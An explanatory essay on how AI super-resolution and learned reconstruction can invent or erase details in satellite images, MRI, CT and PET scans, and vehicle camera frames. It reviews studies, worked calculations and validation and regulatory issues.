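People usually describe a satellite image's resolution by the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres per pixel. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, or about 8 per cent of one pixel.

| Ground width of one pixel | Typical source | Pixels covered by a car (4.5 × 1.8 m) | Pixels covered by a tank's hull (7 × 3.6 m) |
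|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 m | Near-daily commercial images | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 m | Very-high-resolution satellites | 32 | 101 |

In an image with 0.5-metre pixels, a car is about nine pixels long and four wide, so an analyst can see its outline. With 10-metre pixels, the car is smaller than a pixel and can only change the pixel's shade. If the car is 100 units brighter than the road, the pixel becomes about 8 units brighter, and a small patch of pale concrete would have the same effect. For each colour band, software that turns this pixel into half-metre pixels must produce 400 values from one reading, and it could draw a car, the concrete or neither.

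### Adding measurements or relying on the prior

One kind of super-resolution combines several real exposures. Suppose six strips of ground have brightness values of 40, 40, 40, 160, 160 and 160, and each camera pixel averages two neighbouring strips. A single exposure records 40, 100 and 160. The middle reading is ambiguous, like the 2×2 block in earlier sections, because either of the pixel's two strips could be the bright one.

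Now suppose the satellite moves by one strip and takes a second exposure, which records 40 for the second and third strips together and 160 for the fourth and fifth. Since brightness can't be negative, the only rows that fit both exposures have a third strip between 0 and 80 and a fourth between 120 and 200. With the second exposure, we can tell which way the edge runs, but not exactly how strong it is.

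Extra exposures shrink the null space but may not eliminate it. If the strips alternated between 40 and 160, every adjacent pair would average 100, and shifting this camera would not reveal the pattern.

Early super-resolution used known shifts between the images in a sequence, and some later methods combine several Sentinel-2 passes (Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg, 2025, *DiffFuSR*). Those passes are days apart, so combining them works better for buildings than for vehicles, which may have left before the second pass.

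Some satellites also record a black-and-white band with finer resolution than their colour bands. Software can use it to sharpen the colour image, a process called pansharpening. On the US satellite Landsat-8, for example, the black-and-white band has 15-metre pixels and most colour bands have 30-metre pixels.

Sharpening a single image adds no measurements, so any detail the image does not determine comes from the model's prior. Sarmad and colleagues built a system that uses a diffusion model to sharpen single Sentinel-2 images from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. They report that it suppressed hallucination better than competing systems on a standard benchmark.

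Their second stage uses the sharpened red, green and blue image to help sharpen Sentinel-2's other bands, which they argue reduces the risk of hallucination in those bands. However, if the first stage adds a false building edge, the second could copy it into the infrared bands, where an analyst might mistake it for independent confirmation.

A buyer cannot tell from the word "super-resolution" alone which kind of processing an image has had. Planet Labs' *SkySat Imagery Product Specification* (2019) listed a "pre-super resolution" version of its black-and-white images years before the company launched an AI product with a similar name. To find out, a buyer has to ask how many exposures went into each image and whether a trained model added detail.

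### Evidence for farm payments

The European Union's Common Agricultural Policy pays farmers partly according to the area of eligible land they farm, and national paying agencies use satellite images to check claims. Pekel and Kayitakire (2025), in *AI Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, consider whether agencies could use sharpened Sentinel-2 images as evidence. Their argument runs as follows:

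1. An ordinary satellite image is trustworthy because a known physical process connects the light from the ground to each pixel value.
2. A coarse sensor never records details below its resolution, so software cannot uncover them.
3. AI super-resolution fills in those details with statistical guesses, which makes the image partly synthetic.
4. EU rules allow agencies to use alternative data only if it offers "at least equivalent value for the purpose intended". Agencies must therefore validate sharpened images before relying on them.

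The second step is slightly too strong, because the recording does support some sharpened detail. A straight field edge changes the shade of every pixel it crosses, and software can sometimes use those shades to locate the edge to within less than a pixel. The conclusion still holds, because an official looking at the sharpened image cannot tell which details the recording supports.

#### How far to enlarge

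Pekel and Kayitakire recommend enlarging satellite images by no more than about four times in each direction, which produces 16 pixels from one. Agencies need images finer than 0.5 metres to draw field boundaries. Reaching that from Sentinel-2 would mean enlarging its images about 20 times in each direction, which produces 400 pixels from one. Pekel and Kayitakire consider it more realistic to start with 1-metre images and double the resolution.

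The fourfold limit comes from earlier research and is offered as a rough guide. It may be higher for large, uniform cereal fields and lower for small, mixed plots. Staying within the limit does not remove the ambiguity, since forest was confused with farmland in the Sentinel-2 test by Iagaru and colleagues, which used fourfold enlargement.

#### What the examples show

The report compares sharpened Sentinel-2 images with much finer reference images of the same places:

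- **Solar panels.** Regular rows of panels turned into soft, irregular textures that resembled ordinary farmland.
- **A forest edge.** A clear border between trees and grass became a gradual transition.
- **A row of trees.** The row lost much of its straight, continuous shape.

Pekel and Kayitakire attribute the first error to a shortage of solar panels in the training images. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the software. The examples come without error rates, so they show that sharpening can replace real features but not how often it does.

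Even a small error can affect a payment based on a field's area. If sharpening moves one side of a square one-hectare field by 2.5 metres, the measured area changes by 2.5 per cent. An invented pond would reduce the eligible area, and an erased one would increase it.

#### Recommendations

Pekel and Kayitakire advise agencies to record which images AI has enhanced, with which model and version, and what checks followed. Automatic measures would flag suspicious areas and sort them into three priority levels, so that experts could compare the most doubtful ones with aerial photographs, laser scans or pictures taken on the ground. If doubt remained about a farmer's eligibility, the agency would settle it with an unenhanced high-resolution image or a field visit. They also recommend starting with low-risk uses.

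They also point out that many tasks don't need sharpening. For example, a series of ordinary Sentinel-2 images can show whether a farmer has ploughed a large field or planted a winter crop. They consider real high-resolution images or field visits more practical for narrow strips beside rivers.

The recommended validation could use up much of the saving. An agency that buys a sharp image to check an enhanced one no longer needs the enhanced one for that place. Enhancement saves money only if the agency can validate a sample and rely on the results elsewhere. The sample would have to include unusual features such as solar panels, because an average over ordinary fields could hide important errors in those features.

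### Planet's SuperRes and its confidence layer

The satellite company Planet Labs sells AI-sharpened versions of its near-daily images. The company's *Planet SuperRes Is Now Available; See the World More Clearly* presents the product as an aid to human analysts. The description below, including the claims about accuracy, comes from the company's own documents, not from independent tests.

Planet Labs sells the input as 3-metre imagery, but its resolution is 3.7 metres. The output has 2-metre pixels, so each input pixel becomes about 3.4 output pixels. This is a much smaller enlargement than the farm agencies would need, but it can still mislead people about small objects. A car covers about 0.6 of an input pixel and two output pixels, too few to show its shape in either image.

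Planet Labs' SuperRes uses a GAN trained on 120,000 pairs of images, each made up of a PlanetScope image and a sharper one from the company's SkySat satellites. Planet Labs claims that the result "looks natural and remains faithful to the ground truth". Those aims can conflict, because making an image more realistic can make it less accurate, and Planet Labs says elsewhere that part of the training is meant to "prioritize visual realism".

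#### How the confidence score works

SuperRes also produces a confidence map. During training, a second part of the network learns to predict how far each output will be from the true image. Planet Labs converts the predicted mean absolute error (MAE) into a score from 0 to 100:

*confidence* = 100 × (1 − min(*MAE* / 2,500, 1))

The company's published formula omits the outer brackets, but without them no score could fall below 99. A predicted error of 250 gives a score of 90, an error of 1,250 gives 50, and an error of 2,500 or more gives 0.

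A score of 90 means that the network predicts the pixel values to be fairly close to the truth, not that an object has a 90 per cent chance of being real. A pale car on a pale road might change those values very little, so an area where the car is missing could still have a high score on the map.

The training method may create another weakness. The network learns to minimise the absolute difference between the predicted and actual error, which favours predicting the median. Suppose that for one type of blurred input, SuperRes draws the correct detail 60 per cent of the time and is wrong by 1,250 the rest of the time. The average error is 500, which would give a score of 80. The median error is 0, so a perfectly trained network would give a score of 100 every time. Real errors vary more, and Planet's published design does not show how often such a case occurs. Customers could find out by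 checking the scores against real high-resolution images.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Planet Labs explains that the map reflects colour differences between its two types of satellite and errors in lining up their images, as well as hallucination. A low score is a good reason to check an area, but it does not show that SuperRes invented something there.

When a user asked in a question-and-answer session about what looked like solar panels in a sample image, Planet Labs referred to the confidence layer in its reply. The company says on its product page that a human should validate AI-enhanced data before use. An analyst cannot do this reliably from the SuperRes image alone, because a convincing false panel looks like a real one. The analyst needs at least the original PlanetScope image and, if that is too coarse, a sharper image from another satellite.

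### Tests for military use

In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a review for the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus, Meier (2025) distinguishes military images that carry information from a sensor, such as a reconnaissance camera, from those used to influence people, such as propaganda. He expects generative AI to have a large effect on images used for influence, but its effect on sensor images to be mostly limited to synthetic pictures for training detection software.

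Meier's forecast probably underestimates super-resolution. He notes that armed forces collect commercially available information, and a commercial supplier now sells AI-sharpened satellite images. Such images could therefore enter military analysis even if an army never runs a generative model on images from its own sensors.

Standard image-quality scores are a poor guide to whether enhancement will help an analyst. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested nine super-resolution models on two types of satellite image. They used the enhanced images for tasks such as mapping land cover and infrastructure, in 270 combinations of model and task. Better scores for accuracy and structural similarity often did not lead to better maps, and sometimes accompanied worse ones. The tasks were civilian, and the images were enlarged about 17 times in each direction, far beyond the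 limit suggested for farm monitoring. The result still gives a military buyer good reason to test models on the task they will be used for.

#### Finding aircraft

In *Optimization of Imaging Reconnaissance Systems Using Super-Resolution*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2024) ran such a test for aircraft detection, using a public collection of satellite images of military aircraft. According to their preprint, the collection contains 3,842 images and 22,341 labelled objects of 20 types.

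The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN detector on most of the collection and kept 10 per cent of the images for testing. They damaged the test images in seven ways, then restored them with Real-ESRGAN, a GAN that made each image four times as wide and four times as tall. They ran the detector on both the damaged and the restored versions. They also trained a second detector on images that Real-ESRGAN had enlarged.

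The table gives two scores from 0 to 1. *Recall* measures the share of real aircraft that the detector finds, averaged over several standards for how precisely it must locate them. *Mean average precision* (mAP) also accounts for false detections and wrong aircraft types. Each pair of figures shows the score before and after restoration.

| Damage to the image | Recall, original detector | mAP, original detector | mAP, retrained detector |
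|---|---|---|---|
| Even blur | 0.794 → 0.825 | 0.509 → 0.521 | 0.469 → 0.595 |
| Noise | 0.798 → 0.831 | 0.496 → 0.553 | 0.532 → 0.656 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.830 → 0.854 | 0.583 → 0.555 | 0.625 → 0.649 |
| JPEG compression | 0.812 → 0.838 | 0.519 → 0.534 | 0.560 → 0.637 |
| Colour shift | 0.778 → 0.801 | 0.489 → 0.496 | 0.612 → 0.656 |
| Motion blur | 0.494 → 0.416 | 0.236 → 0.172 | 0.207 → 0.114 |
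| Several kinds combined | 0.285 → 0.256 | 0.118 → 0.101 | 0.162 → 0.134 |

Enhancement raised mAP for four of the seven kinds of damage with the original detector and for five with the retrained one. On undamaged images, enlarging and retraining raised mAP from 0.596 to 0.701. Part of the retrained detector's gain on restored images may come from their similarity to its training images, which Real-ESRGAN had also processed.

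With the original detector, restoration lowered mAP for motion blur, reduced contrast and the combined damage, although Bistroń and Piotrowski say that it improved detection for every kind of damage except motion blur. The largest losses occurred with motion blur, where recall fell from 0.494 to 0.416 with the original detector and from 0.403 to 0.269 with the retrained one. In this test, restoring blurred images therefore led the detector to find fewer aircraft, although a drone operator might be especially eager to sharpen such images.

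The researchers suggest that Real-ESRGAN may strengthen false patterns created by the blur, so the detector no longer recognises the aircraft. They also warn that enhancement could cause false alarms, but they did not count any false aircraft that the software added. The study's "precision" figures do not give the share of detections that were real, because they are identical to average precision at 50 per cent overlap wherever the study reports both.

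#### Training images

Generative models can also affect detection through the pictures developers use to train detectors. Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Image Expansion for Long-Range Maritime Vision Tasks*, used several generative services to extend pictures of naval vessels beyond their original borders. Expansion can make a ship look more distant because the ship then takes up less of the frame. The software has to generate the surrounding sea and sky, along with anything else it adds there.

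Human annotators judged the expanded images against fixed criteria focused on context and how people interpreted the scene. Nias and colleagues warn that the software's assumptions can hide uncertainty and mislead both people and models. They chose not to measure a detector's performance, so the study cannot show whether the expanded images improve or worsen it.

*Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, reviews methods for creating images to train military AI. One study it cites found that generated panoramic backgrounds made military object detection 2.5 times as accurate as a simpler method of building the backgrounds did. In the paper's own example, however, a model inserted a military vehicle into a scene without fully preserving its features. If developers label such an image with the original vehicle's type, a detector trained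 on it may learn features that the real vehicle does not have, which could then affect how it judges unenhanced images.

### From a false detail to a wrong strike

An added or erased object would have to pass through several stages before it caused a wrong strike or damage assessment. The evidence is much stronger for the early stages than for the later ones.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
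| Enhancement alters or obscures a real object in an overhead image | Documented | Solar panels and a row of trees in the farm images |
| Enhancement adds a false vehicle or weapon | Inferred | Restoration software invents other objects, and a vehicle may cover less than one input pixel |
| A detector misses a real target after enhancement | Documented in a laboratory | Lower recall for aircraft in images with motion blur |
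| A detector or analyst reports a false target | Inferred | Bistroń and Piotrowski warn of false alarms but do not count them |
| The error reaches people who plan or assess strikes | Inferred | Armed forces use commercial information, and suppliers sell enhanced images |
| Other intelligence fails to correct the error | Inferred | This depends on what other evidence is available and how much time analysts have |
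| Commanders attack the wrong place or misjudge the damage | Inferred | They act on the false report |

This evidence comes from farm images and laboratory tests, so it does not show that enhancement has ever caused a wrong strike. Misidentification had caused deaths before AI enhancement existed. Bistroń and Piotrowski's preprint cites the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 after it was mistaken for an F-14 fighter.

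Even if enhancement rarely adds false objects to images, these errors could matter in a wide search. Suppose an army scans 10,000 sites in a hypothetical search, and 10 of them contain a missile launcher. If the detector finds 9 of the real launchers and enhancement adds a false one at 0.1 per cent of the empty sites, the analysts will receive about 10 false reports and 9 true ones.

Damage assessment is vulnerable to the opposite error. A round hole 3 metres across in a roof covers about 28 pixels at a resolution of 0.5 metres, 0.8 of a pixel at 3 metres and 0.07 at 10 metres. If the training images mostly showed intact roofs, the software might fill in the hole, much as it replaced solar panels with more familiar textures. Commanders might then order a second strike on a building they had already hit, or a relief agency might overlook a damaged house. If the software instead added texture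 that looked like rubble, commanders could believe they had destroyed a target that was still in use.

A second image can help check whether a detail in an enhanced image is real, but only if it adds independent information. If the same program enhances both images, it may repeat the same false detail because it applies the same prior assumptions. An unenhanced image from a higher-resolution satellite, or an image from a different kind of sensor such as radar, would be a better test.

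### How deliberate fakes differ

Faked satellite pictures, such as those associated with the 2026 Iran war, are a separate problem because their makers intend the false content. Meier discusses the use of AI-generated images for military deception and cites a study in which 1,276 people misjudged about half of the synthetic images they saw.

An analyst can often test a suspected fake by asking the satellite operator whether it took the picture. An enhanced image would pass that test, because the satellite, date and location may all be correct even if the vehicle in the picture was never there. The analyst also has to ask the operator for the unenhanced version.

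## Medical scans and vehicle cameras

A satellite operator that sells a sharpened image usually keeps the unsharpened one, but a hospital that shortens a scan has no complete version to go back to, because the scanner never recorded the rest of the data. A car's camera records a full frame, but fog, rain or darkness can hide what is in it, and the car has to act before anyone can check the image.

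### Why scanners record less

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies one line at a time. Hardware limits on its magnetic fields determine how fast it can measure each line, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner records a quarter of the lines. Shorter scans are easier on patients and give them less time to move and blur the image.

Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, describe two older ways to make up for skipped lines. Parallel imaging combines signals from several receiver coils, each with a different sensitivity across the body. Compressed sensing favours images that a few simple patterns can describe. Many such methods look for the image *x* that minimises

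‖*Hx* − *y*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements *y*. The second penalises unlikely images, and *λ* sets the balance between them. In older methods, researchers wrote the rule *R* by hand. Learned reconstruction takes its prior from earlier scans instead. Some of the best networks alternate between correcting the image towards the measurements and removing noise and artefacts.

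Low-dose CT uses fewer X-ray photons to reduce the patient's exposure to radiation. The scanner counts the photons that pass through the body, and each count varies randomly by about its square root. A count of 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1 per cent. At a quarter of the dose, the count falls to about 2,500 and varies by about 50, or 2 per cent. The scanner still takes every measurement, but each one is less reliable, so a strong prior can outweigh a faint but real signal.

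Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that learned reconstruction allowed radiation doses to be cut by about 43 to 81 per cent in studies of chest, abdominal and heart scans. The reduction matters most for children, who are more sensitive to radiation and have more years ahead in which a cancer could develop. Qurashi also warns that, at very low doses or strong settings, the software may suppress subtle findings or create structures that do not exist.

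### Adding a lesion and erasing one

A false lesion can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or treatment, and an erased lesion can delay treatment the patient needs. Erased lesions are harder to catch, because a radiologist who sees a suspicious spot can order another scan but has no reason to investigate tissue that looks healthy.

Common accuracy scores don't distinguish between erasing a real lesion and adding a false one. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 100 and a lesion has a brightness of 150. Erasing the lesion produces a squared error of 2,500 at each of its pixels, and so does adding the same lesion to an image of a healthy brain.

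Software can also make both errors at once by turning an abnormality into a normal structure that was never there.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

All of these errors appeared in some of the best entries to a public competition in 2020. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how eight teams rebuilt brain scans from incomplete data. The organisers set aside 894 of 7,299 complete clinical scans for the final evaluation and removed some of the measurements from those. The complete versions served as ground truth.

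The competition had three tracks. Two used Siemens scanners, one at fourfold acceleration and one at eightfold. The third, called Transfer, used fourfold acceleration on GE and Philips scanners, but teams could train only on Siemens data.

The organisers first chose three finalists in each track by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 when an image is identical to the complete scan. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' versions of six cases per track with the complete scans, without knowing which team had made which image. They ranked the versions by how well each showed the disease or other abnormality.

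| Track | Average SSIM of the three finalists | Radiologists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.964, 0.960, 0.959 | Often little difference in how well the abnormality showed |
| Eightfold | 0.952, 0.944, 0.942 | Several would have accepted none of the images |
| Transfer | 0.940, 0.930, 0.913 | Several would have accepted none of the images |

Muckley and colleagues published an example of invented structure from each track:

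- **Fourfold.** The Neurospin team's software drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal.
- **Eightfold.** The ATB team's software added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with fluid. It also blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass.
- **Transfer.** The ResoNNance team's software added a false groove in the brain's surface, or a prominent vessel.

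All three images had high SSIM scores. SSIM was useful for comparing methods, since the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best average ranking in 16 of the 18 cases. However, the score could not reveal a false vessel in a particular patient's scan.

The opposite failure occurred when one team set the empty air around the head to almost zero, which removed background noise that the reference images contained. This change had no medical importance, but it lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, far more than the gap between any two finalists.

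The challenge's organisers did not count how often software invented structures. None of the three examples came from AIRS Medical, which won every track, so better methods may make fewer such errors. The signal can also fade differently in a faster scan than in a complete scan from which data are discarded. Muckley and colleagues advised testing with real accelerated scans before clinical use.

### What brain MRI studies measure

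The methods have changed since 2020, but many researchers still rely on the kind of score that missed the false vessel. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers test reconstruction software. They searched seven databases in July 2026, screened almost 27,000 records and included 263 studies. They recorded what each study measured but not how well its software performed, so the review cannot show how often software erases or invents a lesion.

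Only 18 of the 263 studies (6.8 per cent) reported both an image-quality score and human readers' assessments of the same data. None calculated how closely a pixel-based score tracked radiologists' diagnostic judgments. Among the method families in the table, studies of generative and self-supervised methods mentioned hallucination or instability most often but used human readers least often.

| Type of method | Studies | Mention hallucination or instability | Use human readers |
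|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing or parallel imaging | 93 | 15% | 26% |
| Motion correction | 57 | 12% | 21% |
| Generative models | 80 | 39% | 11% |
| Self-supervised or unsupervised learning | 17 | 47% | 0% |

These percentages are minimums. Mai and colleagues took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms, so they may have missed reader tests that appeared only in the body of a paper. They also did not fully check how reliable those labels were.

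The choice of test scans creates another gap. Of the 263 studies, 109 named a public dataset, but none used one that specialists had assembled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. A method can therefore rank first on a benchmark without being tested on whether it erases signs of an acute stroke.

#### How little a missing stroke changes the score

Mai and colleagues calculated what erasing a small lesion does to PSNR, the accuracy score measured in decibels:

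change in PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 + *f*(*r* − 1))

Here *f* is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and *r* is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres is about 6 millimetres across. In a 1.4-litre brain, *f* is about 0.00007. If *r* is 100, erasing the stroke changes PSNR by about 0.03 decibels.

Setting *r* to 100 assumes that the typical error inside the lesion is 10 times the error elsewhere. The ratio could be higher for a bright lesion in an otherwise excellent image. If the error were 30 times as large, the score would change by about 0.27 decibels. Someone comparing two versions of the same scan could notice that, but could not tell from the score where the problem was or that it involved a stroke.

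#### A comparison in hospital patients

The review found one direct clinical observation of the loss it describes. In a study of 66 emergency and hospital patients, two neuroradiologists compared a ten-minute scan to a two-minute scan reconstructed with the help of machine learning. The main diagnosis was the same in 65 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less visible on the fast scan.

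The spot could have blended into the surrounding tissue because the fast scan used slices 5 millimetres thick instead of 4 and positioned them differently, so the software may not have been responsible. The patient may have faced the same risk whatever the cause, but a better network would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

Mai and colleagues also cite weak agreement among the fastMRI radiologists, whose agreement on rankings was only 0.457 in the fourfold track and 0.386 in the eightfold track, on a scale from 0 to 1. Muckley and colleagues attribute this mainly to two teams whose images were almost equally good. Experts can disagree about which of two similar images is better and still agree that both show a tumour, so these figures are poor evidence that radiologists disagree about diagnoses.

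The review recommends that researchers test small regions or specific diagnostic tasks, pair scores with assessments by human readers, and make testing across different scanners and protocols a main part of evaluation. It also calls for checks that work without a perfect reference image and for methods designed specifically to detect hallucinations.

### False findings in nuclear medicine

Nuclear medicine scans show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Less tracer or a shorter scan means less radiation or waiting, but a noisier image. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, the published DREAM report, collect examples from three uses of AI:

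- **Removing noise.** Software added false lesions to PET scans and false blood-flow findings to SPECT scans of the heart.
- **Correcting for tissue that absorbs radiation.** Scanners normally use a CT scan for this. Software that worked without one created a false abnormality in a brain scan.
- **Translating one kind of scan into another.** A PET image generated from an MRI scan showed too much glucose uptake in part of the brain, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis about Alzheimer's disease.

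The third use relies most on the prior. MRI shows anatomy, while PET shows activity, which can change before anatomy does. If two patients have identical MRI scans but different brain activity, the software cannot give both of them the right PET image.

Xia and colleagues use other words for errors outside their narrow definition of hallucination. They call a missed lesion an "illusion" and an implausible large error, such as an extra organ, a "delusion". Their examples do not fit these categories neatly. One is a SPECT scan with "false-negative perfusion", which would normally mean that the scan failed to show a real problem with blood flow.

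Xia and colleagues trace many false findings to a mismatch between the training images and the patient. For example, if the training images often show liver lesions, the software may add one to a healthy liver. They recommend training on images from more varied patients and scanners, stating clearly which uses a product is suitable for, and combining several outputs to suppress details that appear in only one.

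They also want hospitals to document hallucinations and report them after a product goes on sale. Experts could draw a box around each one, describe it briefly and rate its severity. With enough records, developers could set a minimum dose below which the risk of false findings outweighs the benefit. The report relies on selected examples, so it does not estimate how common false findings are. Xia and colleagues knew of no nuclear medicine dataset in which experts had labelled them.

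### Evidence that readers benefit

Two studies from the University of Tokyo tested whether super-resolution helps people find small lesions. In both, the researchers made images from the same scanner data using Canon's ordinary learned reconstruction and its super-resolution version. Three readers examined the images without knowing which method had produced each one.

Asari, Yasaka and colleagues published two studies in 2025. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* covers tumours that had spread to the brain, and *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* covers microbleeds, which are tiny deposits left by bleeding. The detection score, which has a maximum of 1, is roughly the chance that a reader rates a real lesion as more suspicious than the most suspicious false mark on a healthy scan.

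| Measure (ordinary → super-resolution) | Brain metastases | Microbleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47 | 69 |
| Real lesions | 117 | 46 |
| Mean detection score | 0.797 → 0.842 | 0.645 → 0.690 |
| Lesions found, reader 1 | 81% → 79% | 48% → 52% |
| Lesions found, reader 2 | 87% → 91% | 41% → 46% |
| Lesions found, reader 3 | 65% → 69% | 41% → 43% |
| False marks, reader 1 | 0.66 → 0.53 per patient | 45 → 39 in total |
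| False marks, reader 2 | 1.04 → 0.89 per patient | 23 → 18 in total |
| False marks, reader 3 | 0.47 → 0.23 per patient | 20 → 9 in total |

The detection score rose in both studies, and every reader made fewer false marks. If super-resolution often added convincing false lesions, readers should have made more false marks. The microbleed study is especially useful here because the researchers identified the real lesions with a separate MRI scan that shows microbleeds more clearly.

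The gain for metastases is modest, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.088. No reader found significantly more lesions in either study, so much of the improvement may come from readers making fewer false marks and judging their confidence better. One reader saw significantly more artefacts in the super-resolution images of microbleeds. Both studies used one hospital's Canon scanners and compared two learned methods, so they do not show whether learned reconstruction is safer than not using it.

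Other studies suggest that hospitals can collect less scan data with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. Qurashi describes a study of 296 patients in which a CT scanner split the X-ray dose between two tubes, so the researchers could compare a full-dose liver image with a one-third-dose image from the same scan. With learned noise removal, the low-dose image was about as good as the full-dose one for finding malignant tumours.

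*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies. Learned reconstruction made one common type of prostate scan 1.56 to 7.7 times faster. Pooled ratings of image quality did not improve significantly, and most studies found little change in how radiologists scored the risk of cancer. Even so, getting the same quality in half the time helps a hospital with a long waiting list.

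### Why an average can hide a rare error

Software can improve radiologists' results on average and still occasionally add a false lesion to a scan. In a hypothetical example, it helps them find 200 more tumours in 10,000 patients and adds a false tumour to 10 scans. Radiologists would do better overall, but 10 patients could have an unnecessary biopsy.

A small study would probably miss the false tumours. At one per 1,000 scans, a study of 47 patients has a 95 per cent chance of containing none. If it finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent.

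To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, a study needs *n* scans:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

In this formula, *p* is the share of scans with an error, and the scans are independent of one another.

| How often the error occurs | Scans needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, they need about 5,990 scans to find an error that occurs once in 1,000. Finding one case also reveals little about the rate. Even finding 10 errors in 10,000 scans would only narrow the true rate to between about 5 and 18 per 10,000.

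Most reader studies are far smaller. In the prostate review, the median test group had 46 patients for one type of scan and 51 for another. The fastMRI collection was large enough to contain rare errors, but six radiologists could not examine thousands of scans in detail. Xia and colleagues say that doctors cannot review every image, and they leave open what the right sample size is.

Researchers can test fewer scans by choosing difficult cases. Suppose that software draws false vessels in 10 per cent of patients with surgical staples, and 1 per cent of patients have staples. The error then affects one patient in 1,000, so a random sample would need 2,995 scans to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. A sample of only patients with staples would need 29. But someone must first suspect that staples cause the error, so researchers need both targeted tests and large random samples.

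### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared some of this software, including SubtlePET and GE HealthCare's Precision DL, according to Xia and colleagues. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices covers products from development to monitoring after sale. It recommends rigorous performance tests and acknowledges that wrong outputs can make a device unreliable, but Xia and colleagues report that it does not mention hallucination by name.

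A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft's advice on average performance without separately counting invented lesions. The FDA receives reports of harm and can require studies after a product goes on sale, but Xia and colleagues note that radiology departments do not have to monitor performance continuously. The American College of Radiology has started a programme, Assess-AI, to fill this gap.

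Mai and colleagues summarise the other main requirements:

- **Guiding principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator** ask for data that represent the intended patients and for test data separate from the training data.
- **The EU's Medical Device Regulation** requires clinical evidence that suits the device's intended purpose.
- **The EU AI Act** sets accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems, although these duties do not apply yet.

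The intended purpose is the most useful of these ideas for finding invented or erased details. If a company claims that its software preserves small strokes, a good average score across whole brains is weak evidence. Mai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their PSNR calculation. A narrower claim, such as that the software reduces noise, needs less evidence, but doctors may still use the image to look for small strokes.

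### Cameras in fog, rain and darkness

A car's detector may be trained mostly on clear images, so restoring a foggy frame first can improve detection, as restoration sometimes does for face recognition. But restoration can also remove a pedestrian from the frame or add an object that was not there.

A standard formula describes what fog does to a pixel:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

*I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* is the brightness without fog, and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The share of light that gets through, *t*, falls with distance. When meteorologists give a visibility of 100 metres, about 5 per cent of the light gets through 100 metres of fog and about 22 per cent gets through 50 metres.

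Suppose that in clear air a pedestrian's coat is 60 brightness levels darker than the road behind it, and the camera's noise is about 3 levels. In fog, only a fraction *t* of the light from the coat and road reaches the camera. Software that knows *t* can restore the full contrast by subtracting the light added by the fog and dividing by *t*, but the division also amplifies the noise.

| Distance | Contrast in the fog | Contrast after correction | Noise after correction |
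|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 13 levels | 60 levels | 13 levels |
| 100 m | 3 levels | 60 levels | 60 levels |

At 50 metres, the pedestrian stands out from the noise both before and after the correction. At 100 metres, the pedestrian's contrast equals the noise in both pictures. A learned method can produce a cleaner result at that distance, but only by using its prior to interpret the faint dark patch as a person or as part of the road.

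Darkness causes a problem similar to that of low-dose CT, because the camera collects too little light for a reliable reading. A raindrop on the lens can be worse, because it may completely hide part of the road, and software that removes the drop then has to invent what was behind it. An empty road is usually a good guess, but it is the most dangerous guess if something is there.

#### Does restoration help a detector?

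The aircraft tests in the previous section are roughly comparable, because reduced contrast is one effect of fog. Restoring images whose contrast had been reduced made the original detector slightly worse but improved the retrained one.

In prostate MRI, Ursprung and colleagues also found that AI detectors trained on conventional scans did worse on scans produced by learned reconstruction, while human readers were less affected. A car maker that adds image restoration should therefore expect to retrain its detector, because a picture that looks clearer to an engineer may be harder for the detector to use.

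Artificially damaged pictures of aircraft seen from above are still a poor substitute for pictures of pedestrians in real fog. A proper test would use frames recorded in bad weather and compare three systems: a detector on the original frames, the same detector on restored frames, and a detector trained on bad-weather frames without restoration. The third system matters because a car maker may not need restoration if training on bad-weather frames works as well.

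The test should count missed objects and false objects separately. A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, while a falsely detected one can make the car brake suddenly with traffic behind it. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar could be used to independently check what was there.

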